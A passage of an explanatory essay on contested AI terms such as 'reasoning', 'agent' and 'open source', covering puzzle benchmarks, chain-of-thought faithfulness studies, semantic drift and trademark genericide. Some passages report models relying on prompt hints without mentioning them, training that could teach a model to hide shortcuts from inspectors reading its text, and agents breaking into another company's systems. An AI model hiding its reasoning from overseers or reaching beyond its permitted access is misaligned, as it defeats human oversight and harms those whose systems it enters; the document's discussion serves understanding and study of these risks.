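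He proposes two measures of how consistent a model is. The first, transformation invariance, compares a model's predictions before and after a change that preserves the logic of a prompt, such as new names for the characters in a puzzle. The total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities should not exceed some small number ε. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For example, if a model answers a question about cats with "yes" at a probability of 0.98 and "no" at 0.02, and the probabilities change to 0.90 and 0.10 when an invented animal replaces the cats, the distance is 0.08.

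Inferential invariance concerns a rule of logic such as modus ponens, which leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Whenever a conclusion follows from a prompt by the rule, the model should give that conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. This measure works only if the prompt asks for one particular conclusion. For example, two conclusions follow from "if it rains, the street is wet", "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining", and they can't both have a probability above one half.

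Højer has not yet applied either measure. He plans to train small models on artificial data whose logical structure he controls. People might not score very well on these measures, since Tversky and Kahneman, whom he cites on invariance, showed that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

His replacement word is "inference", which in statistics means generalising from a sample. But engineers already use it for running a trained model, and logicians use it for drawing a conclusion from premises, which he says the models don't do. The Markov description also proves less than it seems to, because any program on a computer with finite memory moves from state to state, including a theorem prover that never breaks a rule. His point about training is better, and it leads to something measurable whichever word people prefer.

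### Exact rules and reasoning zombies

Rachel Lawrence of Microsoft Research and Jacqueline Maasch of Cornell Tech want to keep the word but make it checkable. In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025), they define reasoning as a process that selects rules and applies them, one after another, to existing beliefs and new evidence, so that the beliefs change in a principled way. Their algorithm starts with a set of rules and beliefs and repeats these steps:

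1. Take in any new evidence.
2. Select a local rule, meaning a rule for changing beliefs.
3. Apply that rule to the current beliefs and evidence to get new beliefs.
4. Select and apply a meta rule, which may change the rules themselves or leave them alone.
5. Record what happened in a trace.
6. Stop if the stopping rule says so, and otherwise return to the first step.

A step is valid if it applies one of the system's current rules exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". It is also sound if the rules, beliefs and evidence behind it are true. A detective who argues flawlessly from a witness's lie reasons validly but not soundly. The system may choose its rules in any way, even at random, and may learn them from data, so the definition does not rule out neural networks.

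Lawrence and Maasch use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that talks like a reasoner but lacks this machinery. They borrow the idea from the zombies that David Chalmers made famous in philosophy, imaginary beings that behave like conscious people but experience nothing. Lawrence and Maasch believe that imperfect reasoning zombies already exist, but they don't try to settle whether today's reasoning models are among them. They ask researchers and marketing staff to stop using "reasoning" for any process that falls short of validity.

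The paper's appendix shows how weak the validity requirement is. A simple program that predicts the next word from word counts satisfies the definition, because it applies the rules of probability exactly. So does a program that answers "4" to every question. By that standard, a large language model also qualifies, because the computer carries out its arithmetic as instructed. It is then hard to see how any program could be a zombie.

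The definition becomes useful once somebody names the rules. A model may follow the rules of matrix multiplication perfectly while breaking the rules of chess. Lawrence and Maasch partly acknowledge this by asking researchers to define reasoning for their particular domain and to show that the system does more than ordinary prediction. A company that claimed its model "reasons" about tax would then have to list the tax rules that the model applies without exception. Few companies could do so, which may be why the proposal appeals more to researchers than to sellers. They presented a short version, *What is AI reasoning?*, in July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

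### Apple's puzzles

The best-known attempt to test reasoning models against rules is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which six Apple researchers published in June 2025. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

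Shojaee and colleagues gave each puzzle to reasoning models. They compared two of these with ordinary models built on the same base, testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode and DeepSeek's R1 against V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better. On large ones every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models wrote less intermediate text as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, though they were well within their token limits. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help.

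The results on small puzzles show that the product sense of "reasoning" differs from the problem-solving sense. Suppose a salesman says that R1 is a reasoning model and a customer says that it can't reason because it failed a puzzle. If they apply Chalmers's test and drop the word, they agree that the model writes intermediate text and that it got the puzzle wrong. Their dispute is verbal, but the customer may still lose money, because providers charge by the token and the name "reasoning model" suggests better answers.

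### The replies to Apple

Critics found a serious error in the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. As Alex Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), Apple had tested six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, which has no solution, and counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen says an AI model wrote most of that paper. Lawsen also noticed that models sometimes cut a list of moves short and wrote that they were doing so to save space. When asked instead for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

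In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), three Pfizer researchers calculated that a model that gets each move right with a probability of 0.9999 would finish a 13-disk puzzle only 44 percent of the time, because the puzzle takes 8,191 moves. They also gave OpenAI's o4-mini the river puzzle. Without tools, it sometimes declared solvable versions impossible. When it could run code, it simulated one plan, found that the plan failed, switched to another and solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four.

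Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the impossible cases and the largest Hanoi puzzles, and answered the other criticisms. The models went wrong long before they reached their output limits. With eight disks, the first illegal move came at about move 40 of 255. At the error rate the Pfizer researchers assumed, the first mistake would come, on average, near move 10,000. A constant error rate high enough to cause a mistake around move 40 would also ruin about half of all five-disk solutions, but Claude solved those almost every time. So the models must have made more mistakes per move as the puzzles grew, which neither the length of the answer nor bad luck explains.

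A replication supports each side on a different puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi in short stretches, so that it never had to write a long list of moves, and the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. But when the river-crossing test included only solvable puzzles, the model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

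Apple's researchers defended not letting the models use tools by comparing themselves to a teacher who makes students integrate by hand. The teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the students can do the steps. Lawsen thought this tested only whether a model could type out the moves, since a model that writes a correct program has understood the puzzle. Both sides agree that the models could write a program that solves the puzzle but could not write out hundreds of moves without a mistake. Apple's researchers don't call this reasoning because they have rule-following in mind, while Lawsen does because he has problem-solving in mind. Why the errors multiplied still needed explaining, and that is a question about the models rather than the word.

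Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a training quirk in now-obsolete models had caused Apple's results, and that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He did not publish a rerun of the puzzles to support this, and Apple did not make its researchers available to the magazine.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with nine puzzles on somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and again found sudden drops, often of more than 50 percent. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grow, so a sudden collapse indicates pattern matching. But by their own formula, even a model that follows the rules steadily and very reliably would collapse, because each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of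 moves. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 0.999, it solves 97 percent of five-disk puzzles, 77 percent of eight-disk ones, 36 percent of ten-disk ones and only 2 percent of twelve-disk ones.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested models on formulas built from a chain of hidden terms that have to be recovered in order. At each stage they gave a model all the earlier terms, already correct, with a fresh batch of data, and asked only for the next term, so mistakes could not carry over from one stage to the next. A short program can find each term quickly, but the models' success still collapsed as the chain grew longer, later for the strongest models than for small ones. The collapse did not occur when the models could write and run code. Each stage requires more bookkeeping than the last, so slips within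 a stage may explain much of the result.

### What AI's mathematical results settle

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt. The problem, which Paul Erdős raised in 1946, asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof was new, and mathematicians can check each of its many steps without knowing how the model found it. Quanta Magazine notes that reasoning models had also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In the problem-solving sense, reasoning models do reason, and in mathematics they do it at a level very few people reach.

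A correct proof does not show that the model reasons in the rule-following sense. Every line of the finished proof obeys the rules, but the search for it may have involved many guesses, as a mathematician's often does. Some systems use a separate program to enforce the rules, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus does with Lean, which checks proofs mechanically. Bubeck said that the unit distance proof did not need such a program, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean".

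| System | Writes text first | Solves problems with several steps | Applies the relevant rules exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | Yes, in arithmetic | Yes |
| Program that always answers "4" | No | No | Only its own trivial rule |
| Apple's 2025 models on eight disks | Yes | Rarely | No |
| OpenAI's model on unit distances | Yes | Yes | In the finished proof, though perhaps not in the search |

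One person may say the model reasons because of the proof, while another denies it because of the search. If they agree on how the model will perform on the next problem, their dispute is verbal. If only one of them expects it to fail on a slightly altered version, they disagree about a fact, which an experiment like Højer's or Apple's could settle. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anybody calls that reasoning.

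That reliability matters more when the result is hard to check. Mathematicians can verify a proof line by line, so they don't need to know how a model found it. A doctor who asks a model whether a rare combination of symptoms needs surgery often can't check the answer that way. A study by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found models solving visual puzzles through superficial shortcuts. She argues that people need a system to reach the right answer for the right reason if they are to trust it in fields where they can't verify its work. Lawrence and Maasch make the same argument about medicine and policing.

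### Whether the text drives the answer

People without such a check may turn to the model's intermediate text. Some safety researchers also read it, or have other programs read it, to catch a model that is cheating or planning something harmful. They rely on the text to show how the model reached its answer.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the intermediate text a model produces usually doesn't count as reasoning. His group presented *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* at ICML in 2026. He does not deny that reasoning models work, and he called this a "wondrous" time when Quanta asked him about the unit distance proof. He thinks models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls approximate retrieval. In his view, the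 intermediate text makes useful continuations more likely, much as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory, and the meaning of the words hardly matters.

His laboratory found evidence for this in 2025, when it replaced a model's correct intermediate text with wrong or irrelevant text and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable steps. Kempt and Lavie point out that the model still needed extra tokens, because it failed when it had neither dots nor steps. The dots gave it room to compute, even though a reader could learn nothing from them.

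In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues measured how much each reasoning step affects a model's answer. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes. For example, if altering a step moves the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in one case and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the other, its score is 0.06. They classed steps with a score of 0.005 or less as decorative.

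On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for the larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely hurt performance. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the shortened texts and reported that its reasoning became 66 percent shorter with no loss of accuracy. However, their token counts fell from 732 to 488, a cut of one third.

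"Decorative" is a loaded word for some of these steps. A student who checks a sum and finds it correct has written a line that changes nothing, but the check is not a pretence. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, however, the self-check really was for show, because it was right and the altered numbers before it were wrong, yet the model still gave the wrong answer. The researchers tested only models with downloadable weights, on well-known sets of mathematics problems and on commonsense questions. These models may have partly memorized the answers, so the percentages could be lower on problems that are hard for them.

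*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates the importance of a reasoning step by having the model finish the problem many times from that point and seeing how much the step changed its chance of success. The study also re-examines a popular test of honesty, in which researchers add a hint such as "an expert thinks the answer is B" and check whether the model mentions it. When the prompt contained a hint, most of the steps the model wrote made no difference to the result. A model can therefore pass the test by mentioning the hint even when its written steps had nothing to do with how it got the answer.

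### What is at stake for people who check models

Bubeck told Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read its text. Kambhampati disagrees. Even if both avoided the words "reasoning" and "thinking", they would still differ over whether the text a model writes describes how it reached its answer. Buyers can also confuse the product sense of "reasoning" with the rule-following sense, since someone who hears that a model "reasons" and sees numbered steps will naturally take the steps for a record of rules applied in order.

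Even if every step in a model's intermediate text matters, the text could leave something out. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models relied on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Training could make such omissions more common. If a developer penalises a model whenever its intermediate text mentions a shortcut, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts or only to stop mentioning them, and an inspector who read only the text could not tell which had happened.

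The True-Thinking Score would not help, because it measures whether the written steps affect the answer, not whether anything unwritten does. Inspectors need to know both. A high score could be more dangerous than a low one if the text leaves out much of what affects the answer, because the text would still look trustworthy in every test that altered it.

Calling a model's intermediate text "thinking" might make people check its output less carefully, and that would be fairly easy to test. An experimenter could give two groups the same answers and intermediate text, with some errors planted, and call the text "thinking" for one group and "intermediate output" for the other. If the first group missed more errors, companies would have a good reason to change the word, even if philosophers decided that the models do think.

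Most users can't inspect the raw text that reasoning models produce. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has not published this text since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models.

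## How word meanings drift, and how sellers use ambiguity

Words can gradually change meaning across a community, which linguists call semantic drift. In English, "meat" once meant any kind of food, and "dog" meant one particular breed. Drift makes misuse hard to prove, because an AI company accused of using a word too loosely can answer that the word's meaning has changed.

Historical linguists have catalogued many ways that word meanings change. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) reduces six of them to three scales. A word can come to cover more things or fewer. It can strengthen or weaken, as "astonish" weakened from a word for striking with thunder. Its associations can also improve, as with "knight", or worsen, as with "knave"; both began as words for a boy servant.

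The AI terms have both broadened and narrowed. "Open source" broadened when people applied it to models released as weights alone. Among programmers, "agent" narrowed from anything that senses and acts to a language model running tools in a loop, while sellers broadened it to include scripted chatbots. The change in "reasoning" looks more like metaphor, which the three scales leave out. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, give the example of "grasp", which passed from holding to understanding. Nobody now takes "grasp" in that sense as a claim about hands, and "reasoning model" may one day be as harmless, but many buyers still take it as a claim about how the model works.

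### Technical terms that spread and blur

In *Concept Creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) described how psychology's words for harm, such as "abuse", "trauma" and "addiction", had spread outward to new kinds of behaviour and downward to milder cases. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* gives the example of "bullying". In the 1970s psychologists used the word for aggression between children that was repeated, intentional and directed at someone less powerful. People now also use it for a single unintended act, for conduct among adults and for aggression against a superior.

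"Open source" has followed a similar path. It spread outward from programs to models, and downward to releases without training code and then to licences that restrict use. One of Haslam's explanations, that societies have become more sensitive to harm, doesn't apply here. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "opprobrium entrepreneurs", people who deliberately widen a condemned category to cover more conduct, fits better. Someone selling a restricted model has a reason to widen an admired category instead, so that it covers the product.

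Researchers have found clearer evidence that concepts broaden than that they weaken. According to Baes and colleagues, studies of psychology journals found that "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma" had broadened, but studies of whether words such as "anxiety" and "grief" had weakened gave mixed results. Baes and colleagues therefore tested for weakening by counting how often writers put one of eleven adjectives, such as "severe" or "serious", before "mental illness". If writers use these adjectives more and more, the term alone has probably lost force. Someone could run the same count on AI terms. Amazon's "fully open-weights", the European Commission's "truly free and open-source" and the "fully autonomous" software that Gartner warned about may be signs that writers no longer trust the terms alone, though three phrases are too few to show a trend.

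Software development writer Martin Fowler described a similar process in 2006 and called it semantic diffusion. In his account, quoted in Willison's *Semantic Diffusion* (2025), a person or group coins a term, often with a good definition, and the term then spreads "in a way that weakens that definition". Fowler compared this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it to one another. He thought popular terms were most at risk, and gave "agile" and "web 2.0" as examples. A reader's blog post, *semantic diffusion* (2006), added "software architecture", a term that two researchers coined in 1992 and that software firms soon claimed to have.

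Willison's own example is "vibe coding", which Andrej Karpathy coined for building software with a language model without reviewing the code. By March 2025 Willison was complaining that people used it for any code a model writes, and that they had similarly blurred the meaning of "prompt injection", a term Willison had coined. He blamed people who had not read to the end of Karpathy's post. Karpathy didn't try to enforce the original meaning. He replied that definitions would take time to settle and that in practice he usually still looked at the code. So a term's meaning can blur within weeks just because people repeat it carelessly, and blurring is not by itself evidence that sellers caused it.

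A later blog post, *Semantic Diffusion* (2026), recalls Fowler's optimistic argument that "object-oriented" and "patterns" had also blurred and then recovered. Fowler's account fits "open source" well, since a known group coined the term and a written definition followed within weeks. It fits "agent" and "reasoning" badly because neither had an agreed definition to lose. The programmers who settled on "tools in a loop" gave "agent" a sharper meaning, though only within their trade.

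### Measuring drift

Computational linguists measure drift by tracking which words appear near each other. A program gives each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and adjusts the numbers until they predict the word's neighbours. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained a separate set of vectors for each decade, using texts in English, French, German and Chinese.

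Word vectors from different decades are not directly comparable, because each training run can point its axes in any direction. Hamilton and colleagues therefore looked for the single rotation that brings all of one decade's vectors as close as possible to the next decade's. A rotation leaves the angles between words within a decade unchanged. They then measured the cosine distance between each word's old and new vectors. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

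The following example uses invented vectors with two numbers each, all of length 1.

| Word | 2005 | 2025, as trained | 2025, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| travel | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| software | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| agent | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) |

A quarter turn puts "travel" and "software" back where they were, so the remaining movement of "agent" is relative to other words. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers. For the old and new vectors of "agent", that is 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.8, so the distance, 1 minus the cosine, is 0.2. The cosine between "agent" and "software" has risen from 0.6 to 0.96, while the cosine with "travel" has fallen from 0.8 to 0.28. Without the rotation, the distance for "agent" would have been 1.6, and "travel" would have appeared to move by 1.

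Hamilton and colleagues checked the method on changes that historians of English had already documented, such as the shift of "broadcast" from scattering seed to transmitting signals. One common way of training the vectors, word2vec, correctly identified the direction of every known change on the largest English collection. When they looked for the ten words in English fiction that had changed most between the 1900s and the 1990s, seven of the results had really changed. Others on the lists, such as "romance", appeared because scanned novels included advertisements.

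They then proposed two laws. Under the law of conformity, common words change more slowly. The rate of change is proportional to a word's frequency raised to a power between −0.30 and −1.24, depending on the collection. At −0.30, a word ten times as common as another changes about half as fast. Under the law of innovation, words with more senses change faster than equally common words with fewer senses. They estimated the number of senses by measuring how often the words that appear near a given word also appear near each other. If those words rarely do, the given word is probably used in several unrelated contexts. "Agent" is a fairly common word with many senses, so the first law predicts slower change and the second predicts faster change.

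Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested the laws on text in which no meaning could have changed. They shuffled samples of twentieth-century English fiction so that each "decade" contained text from the whole century. Common words still seemed to change more slowly. The correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 in the real text and −0.747 in the shuffled text.

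The reason is sampling error. Ten tosses of a fair coin can easily give 70 percent heads, while a thousand tosses almost never will. Similarly, a program given only a few hundred uses of a rare word computes a slightly different vector from each sample. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that the average distance between two samples of the same word equals the variance between samples, so it is always above zero. If shuffled text gave a distance of 0.15 for "agent" in the example, most of the measured 0.2 would be noise.

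The critique weakens both laws without fully refuting them. Frequency explained 67 percent of the variation in the real text and 56 percent in the shuffled text, so it probably has some effect. Adding the number of senses raised the figure for the real text by only one point. Hamilton and colleagues could also reply that they chose word2vec because they knew another technique exaggerated the effect of frequency, and the critics relied mostly on that technique. The critics reported similar results with word2vec, but only in a footnote. A survey, *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), concluded that whether such laws exist was still an open question.

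Researchers now usually compute a vector for each use of a word, whereas an older method averaged all uses into one vector, mixing the travel agent with the coding agent. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, match each use in one period with the most similar use in the other and average the distances. Suppose nine in ten recent uses of "agent" have an old counterpart at a distance of 0.1, and the tenth is a new kind of use whose nearest old counterpart is 0.9 away. The average distance is 0.18 from new to old but still 0.1 from old to new, which suggests the word has gained a sense and lost none. On test words in seven languages, a variant that matches uses one to one reached a correlation of 0.694 with human ratings of change, compared with 0.635 for the usual average over all pairs.

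That is good enough to rank words roughly, but not to show that a company has misused one. Goworek and Dubossarsky also cite work showing that when researchers run such methods on a whole vocabulary, many of the highest scores reflect new topics rather than new meanings. Hamilton and colleagues had found the same problem with "male", which had appeared in new discussions of gender equality without changing its meaning. A flood of news about AI would change which words appear near "agent", even if its meaning stayed the same.

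The human ratings are also uncertain. Phan-Tat and colleagues noted that annotators agreed only moderately on the most influential benchmark, a 2020 competition with only 37 English target words. The benchmark also compares just two periods, so it cannot show when a change began or whether it reversed. A study of "open source" would need that timing to tell whether usage changed before or after the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its AI definition in October 2024. Language models may make such a study practical. In *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), GPT-4o, given a few examples, scored between 88 and 91 percent at matching uses of words to their slang or standard senses. A researcher could ask a model to classify each month's news articles by whether they use "open source" to mean downloadable weights or something more demanding.

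### Google's agents and the plain loop

Even a perfect measurement would show only that a word's meaning had changed. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine who benefits. They accept that most polysemy is innocent. They call it "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", when someone uses a technically redefined term to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the ability to deny that meaning later.

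LaCroix and colleagues give the example of Google's description of AI agents as "software systems that use AI to pursue goals and complete tasks" for users. Google also says that agents have planning, memory and reasoning, and some autonomy "to make decisions, learn, and adapt". LaCroix and colleagues compare this description with the simple tool loop that such a system runs.

Google could defend each of its words, but a reader who knows only their everyday senses will imagine something close to an employee. The "planning" may be a list of steps that the model writes before it starts, the "memory" may be earlier text that stays in the model's input, and the "autonomy" may be that the model, not a programmer, chooses the next tool. "Learn" is the hardest to defend. A customer may expect the agent to get better at the job every week, as a new employee might, but in the plain loop the model's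 weights never change. Only text accumulates, such as the results of earlier steps or notes saved in a file.

But the plain description can mislead too. LaCroix and colleagues write that an agentic system is "simply" a loop and that any appearance of initiative comes from repeated calls to the model. The loop is the same whether the model is weak or strong, so a reader who knew only about the loop would not have expected OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The everyday word "agent" would have been a better guide to what a system might do.

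The evidence that Google's wording misled anyone is also thin. LaCroix and colleagues point to headlines that followed Google's 2025 announcements, such as one about who is to blame when AI agents fail, but the order of events doesn't show that Google's wording caused them. People also see intentions without being prompted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people who watched triangles and circles move around saw pursuit, conflict and fear. Customers might therefore attribute intentions to a program that books their flights, whatever its maker called it. To isolate the effect of the word, an experimenter would have to show two groups the same product at work under different names.

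### Whether anyone has to intend it

LaCroix and colleagues say that strategic polysemy occurs when a speaker intends to convey distinct senses of a term. They then argue that nobody has to intend to deceive, and that a term can work strategically even if the speaker sincerely means only one thing by it, because what matters is that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that institutions reward it. These two claims conflict, since a speaker who sincerely means one thing does not intend to convey two.

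The broader claim is right about effects, because a customer who buys the wrong product is no better off if the seller was sincere. The claim also explains how a company can benefit from ambiguity that no employee planned. Whoever wrote each of OpenAI's two conflicting definitions of agents may have believed it, but the company could still use the one about independence to attract customers and the one about tools to answer critics.

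The definition of glosslighting is too broad, though. Statisticians call a result "significant" when it would be unlikely to arise by chance, and they know that newspaper readers will take the word to mean "important". Researchers gain attention from the mistake and can always fall back on the technical sense. If foreseeable effects and rewards were enough, much of science would be glosslighting. Almost any technical term lets its users retreat to a narrower meaning, so a critic needs to show that somebody has done so. The best evidence would be a speaker who used the wide sense to sell, gave the narrow one when challenged, and then went back to the wide one.

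LaCroix and colleagues say that people who keep using a misleading term show "wilful disregard", and that caveats like the one Wei and colleagues attached to "reasoning" do not excuse them. But people can wilfully disregard a problem only if they know about it. So a foreseeable effect is not enough for blame, which requires knowing that the term misleads but not intending to deceive. That knowledge is easier to establish for a company that has received complaints than for a student who picked up the word from a textbook.

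The word "glosslighting" has the same problem. It evokes "gaslight", so most readers will hear an accusation of psychological abuse. LaCroix and colleagues explain in a footnote that gaslighting need not be intentional and that glosslighting probably involves different psychological processes. They use a familiar, emotionally powerful word while being able to fall back on a narrower meaning, which comes close to meeting their own definition of glosslighting.

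### Telling sellers' pressure from ordinary change

Careless repetition can blur a term without any marketing, so evidence that sellers helped blur it has to be something that ordinary drift would not produce.

| What to compare | Expected from ordinary drift | Expected from sellers' pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Order of change | Many kinds of writer change at about the same time | Marketing changes first and other writers follow |
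| One company's marketing and its documentation | Both change together | Marketing broadens while documentation and contracts keep the narrow sense |
| Direction | Some words broaden and others narrow | Admired words broaden to cover more products |
| What happens when a label becomes costly | Little change | Sellers drop the word and keep the product |

No single row is conclusive. Companies produce much of the writing about AI, so a word's meaning may change first in their texts simply because they need the word first. Researchers would also want to follow a word like "tokenizer", which doesn't help sell products, to see how much AI vocabulary shifts without commercial pressure. The shuffled-text test would then show how much of the change in either kind of word was noise.

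The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's two definitions fit the second row, but that is only one case. The recent move from "open source" to "open weight" counts against the third, because Amazon and Mistral gave up an admired label for a more modest one. The move fits the fourth row better if the companies were avoiding an argument about their licences.

A change in the law could provide the cleanest test of whether incentives drive sellers' choice of words. The EU's exemption for open source models gives companies little reason to change their language, because it depends on the licence and not on what the supplier calls the model. California's SB 1106, which stalled in August 2026, would have attached legal consequences to "agentic AI". If it had passed and vendors had then begun to sell the same products as "assistants", that would have been strong evidence that incentives were driving the choice.

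### What the public takes the words to mean

There is little direct evidence of what people outside the industry take "open source AI", "AI agent" or "reasoning" to mean. The closest studies involve specialists. Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter, and Lee and colleagues read posts about openness by enthusiasts who run models at home.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 200 adults in the United States after giving them a short definition of "AI agent" and pictures of chatbots and robots. This was sensible for a study of attitudes, since everyone was answering about the same thing, but it means the answers cannot show how participants would have understood the term on their own. The pictures also presented chatbots as agents, which companies disagree about. IBM's definition, for example, excludes them.

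Software practitioners may overestimate how well they understand their AI assistants. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.0 percent of survey respondents believed they fully understood how their assistants behave, but almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. The interviewees were a different sample and had more room to express doubt, so overconfidence may not explain the whole gap. The study also found that 67.0 percent check an assistant's reasoning trace, logs or record of actions, so it matters whether they take the trace for a true account of how the model reached its answer. These findings concern how the software behaves, though, and a person could understand that perfectly while using "agent" in an unusual sense.

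Publication counts show when researchers used a term most, but not what they meant by it. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) found that Google Scholar results for "software agents" peaked between 2005 and 2015, at more than 16,000 for each five-year period. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the word through the research literature from 1973 and concludes that there was no consensus on its meaning even in the early days, though this is evidence about researchers, not customers.

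A better survey would describe a product and ask what people infer from its label. For example, it could tell one group that a model is "open source" and another that the model is "open weight", then ask both groups whether outsiders can inspect the training data and whether any company may sell access to the model. If the first group said yes more often, the label would be leading people to believe things that are false of many models sold under it. Trademark lawyers already use surveys to test whether the public treats a brand name as an ordinary word.

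## Genericide: how brand names become common words

Genericide is the loss of trademark rights when the public starts using a brand name as the common name of a product. American courts ruled that this had happened to "aspirin" in 1921, "cellophane" in 1936, "escalator" in 1950 and "thermos" in 1963, according to Neves de Carvalho, Thompson and Li's *Genericide Survey Highlights Differences in Cancellation Actions Worldwide* (2022). Judges in such cases have to find out what ordinary buyers take a word to mean, and researchers have hardly tried to do this for "open source AI" or "agent".

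A trademark identifies the producer responsible for a product. In *Trademarks in Conversation*, Heymann (2022) compares buying to a trip round a supermarket. The shopper first looks for the right aisle, such as colas, and then for a particular product on the shelf, such as Pepsi. Trademark law protects the words people use to find the particular product but leaves the aisle names for everyone to use, because a rival who couldn't write "cola" on a can would struggle to tell buyers what was in it. Whether a word is protected depends on the product, so "Apple" is a trademark for computers but not for fruit.

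### How Thermos lost its name

The trial judge in *American Thermos Prod. Co. v. Aladdin Industries, Inc.* (D. Conn. 1962) found that the American Thermos Bottle Company started selling vacuum-insulated bottles in 1907, competing with firms that called theirs "vacuum bottles". For sixteen years its advertising almost never used that phrase. The company sold "Thermos bottles" and boasted in its 1910 catalogue that Thermos was a household word. In 1917 it told dealers that other people's use of the name was free advertising worth three to four million dollars.

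A judge hinted in 1922 that "thermos" might be merely descriptive, and the company that owned the trademark then added "vacuum bottle" to its labels. But over the next thirty years it sent at most three dozen letters of protest to dictionaries, magazines and other publishers outside the trade. Its managers worried about losing the name but also liked the publicity. One of them wrote in 1952 that a lawsuit might come before a judge who himself used "thermos" as a common word.

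The company finally sued in 1958, when a rival, Aladdin, planned to sell "thermos bottles". The trial judge ruled that the word had become generic, partly because the company had failed to defend it. The Second Circuit upheld the ruling in *King-Seeley Thermos Co. v. Aladdin Industries, Incorporated* (1963), though it doubted that the company was at fault and thought fault made no difference. It followed Learned Hand, the judge in the aspirin case, who thought the only question was what buyers understood by the word. If they took it to mean only a kind of product, a company's efforts to teach them that it was a brand did not count. Nor did it matter that rivals could have used "vacuum bottle" instead, because shoppers who asked for a thermos meant any vacuum bottle.

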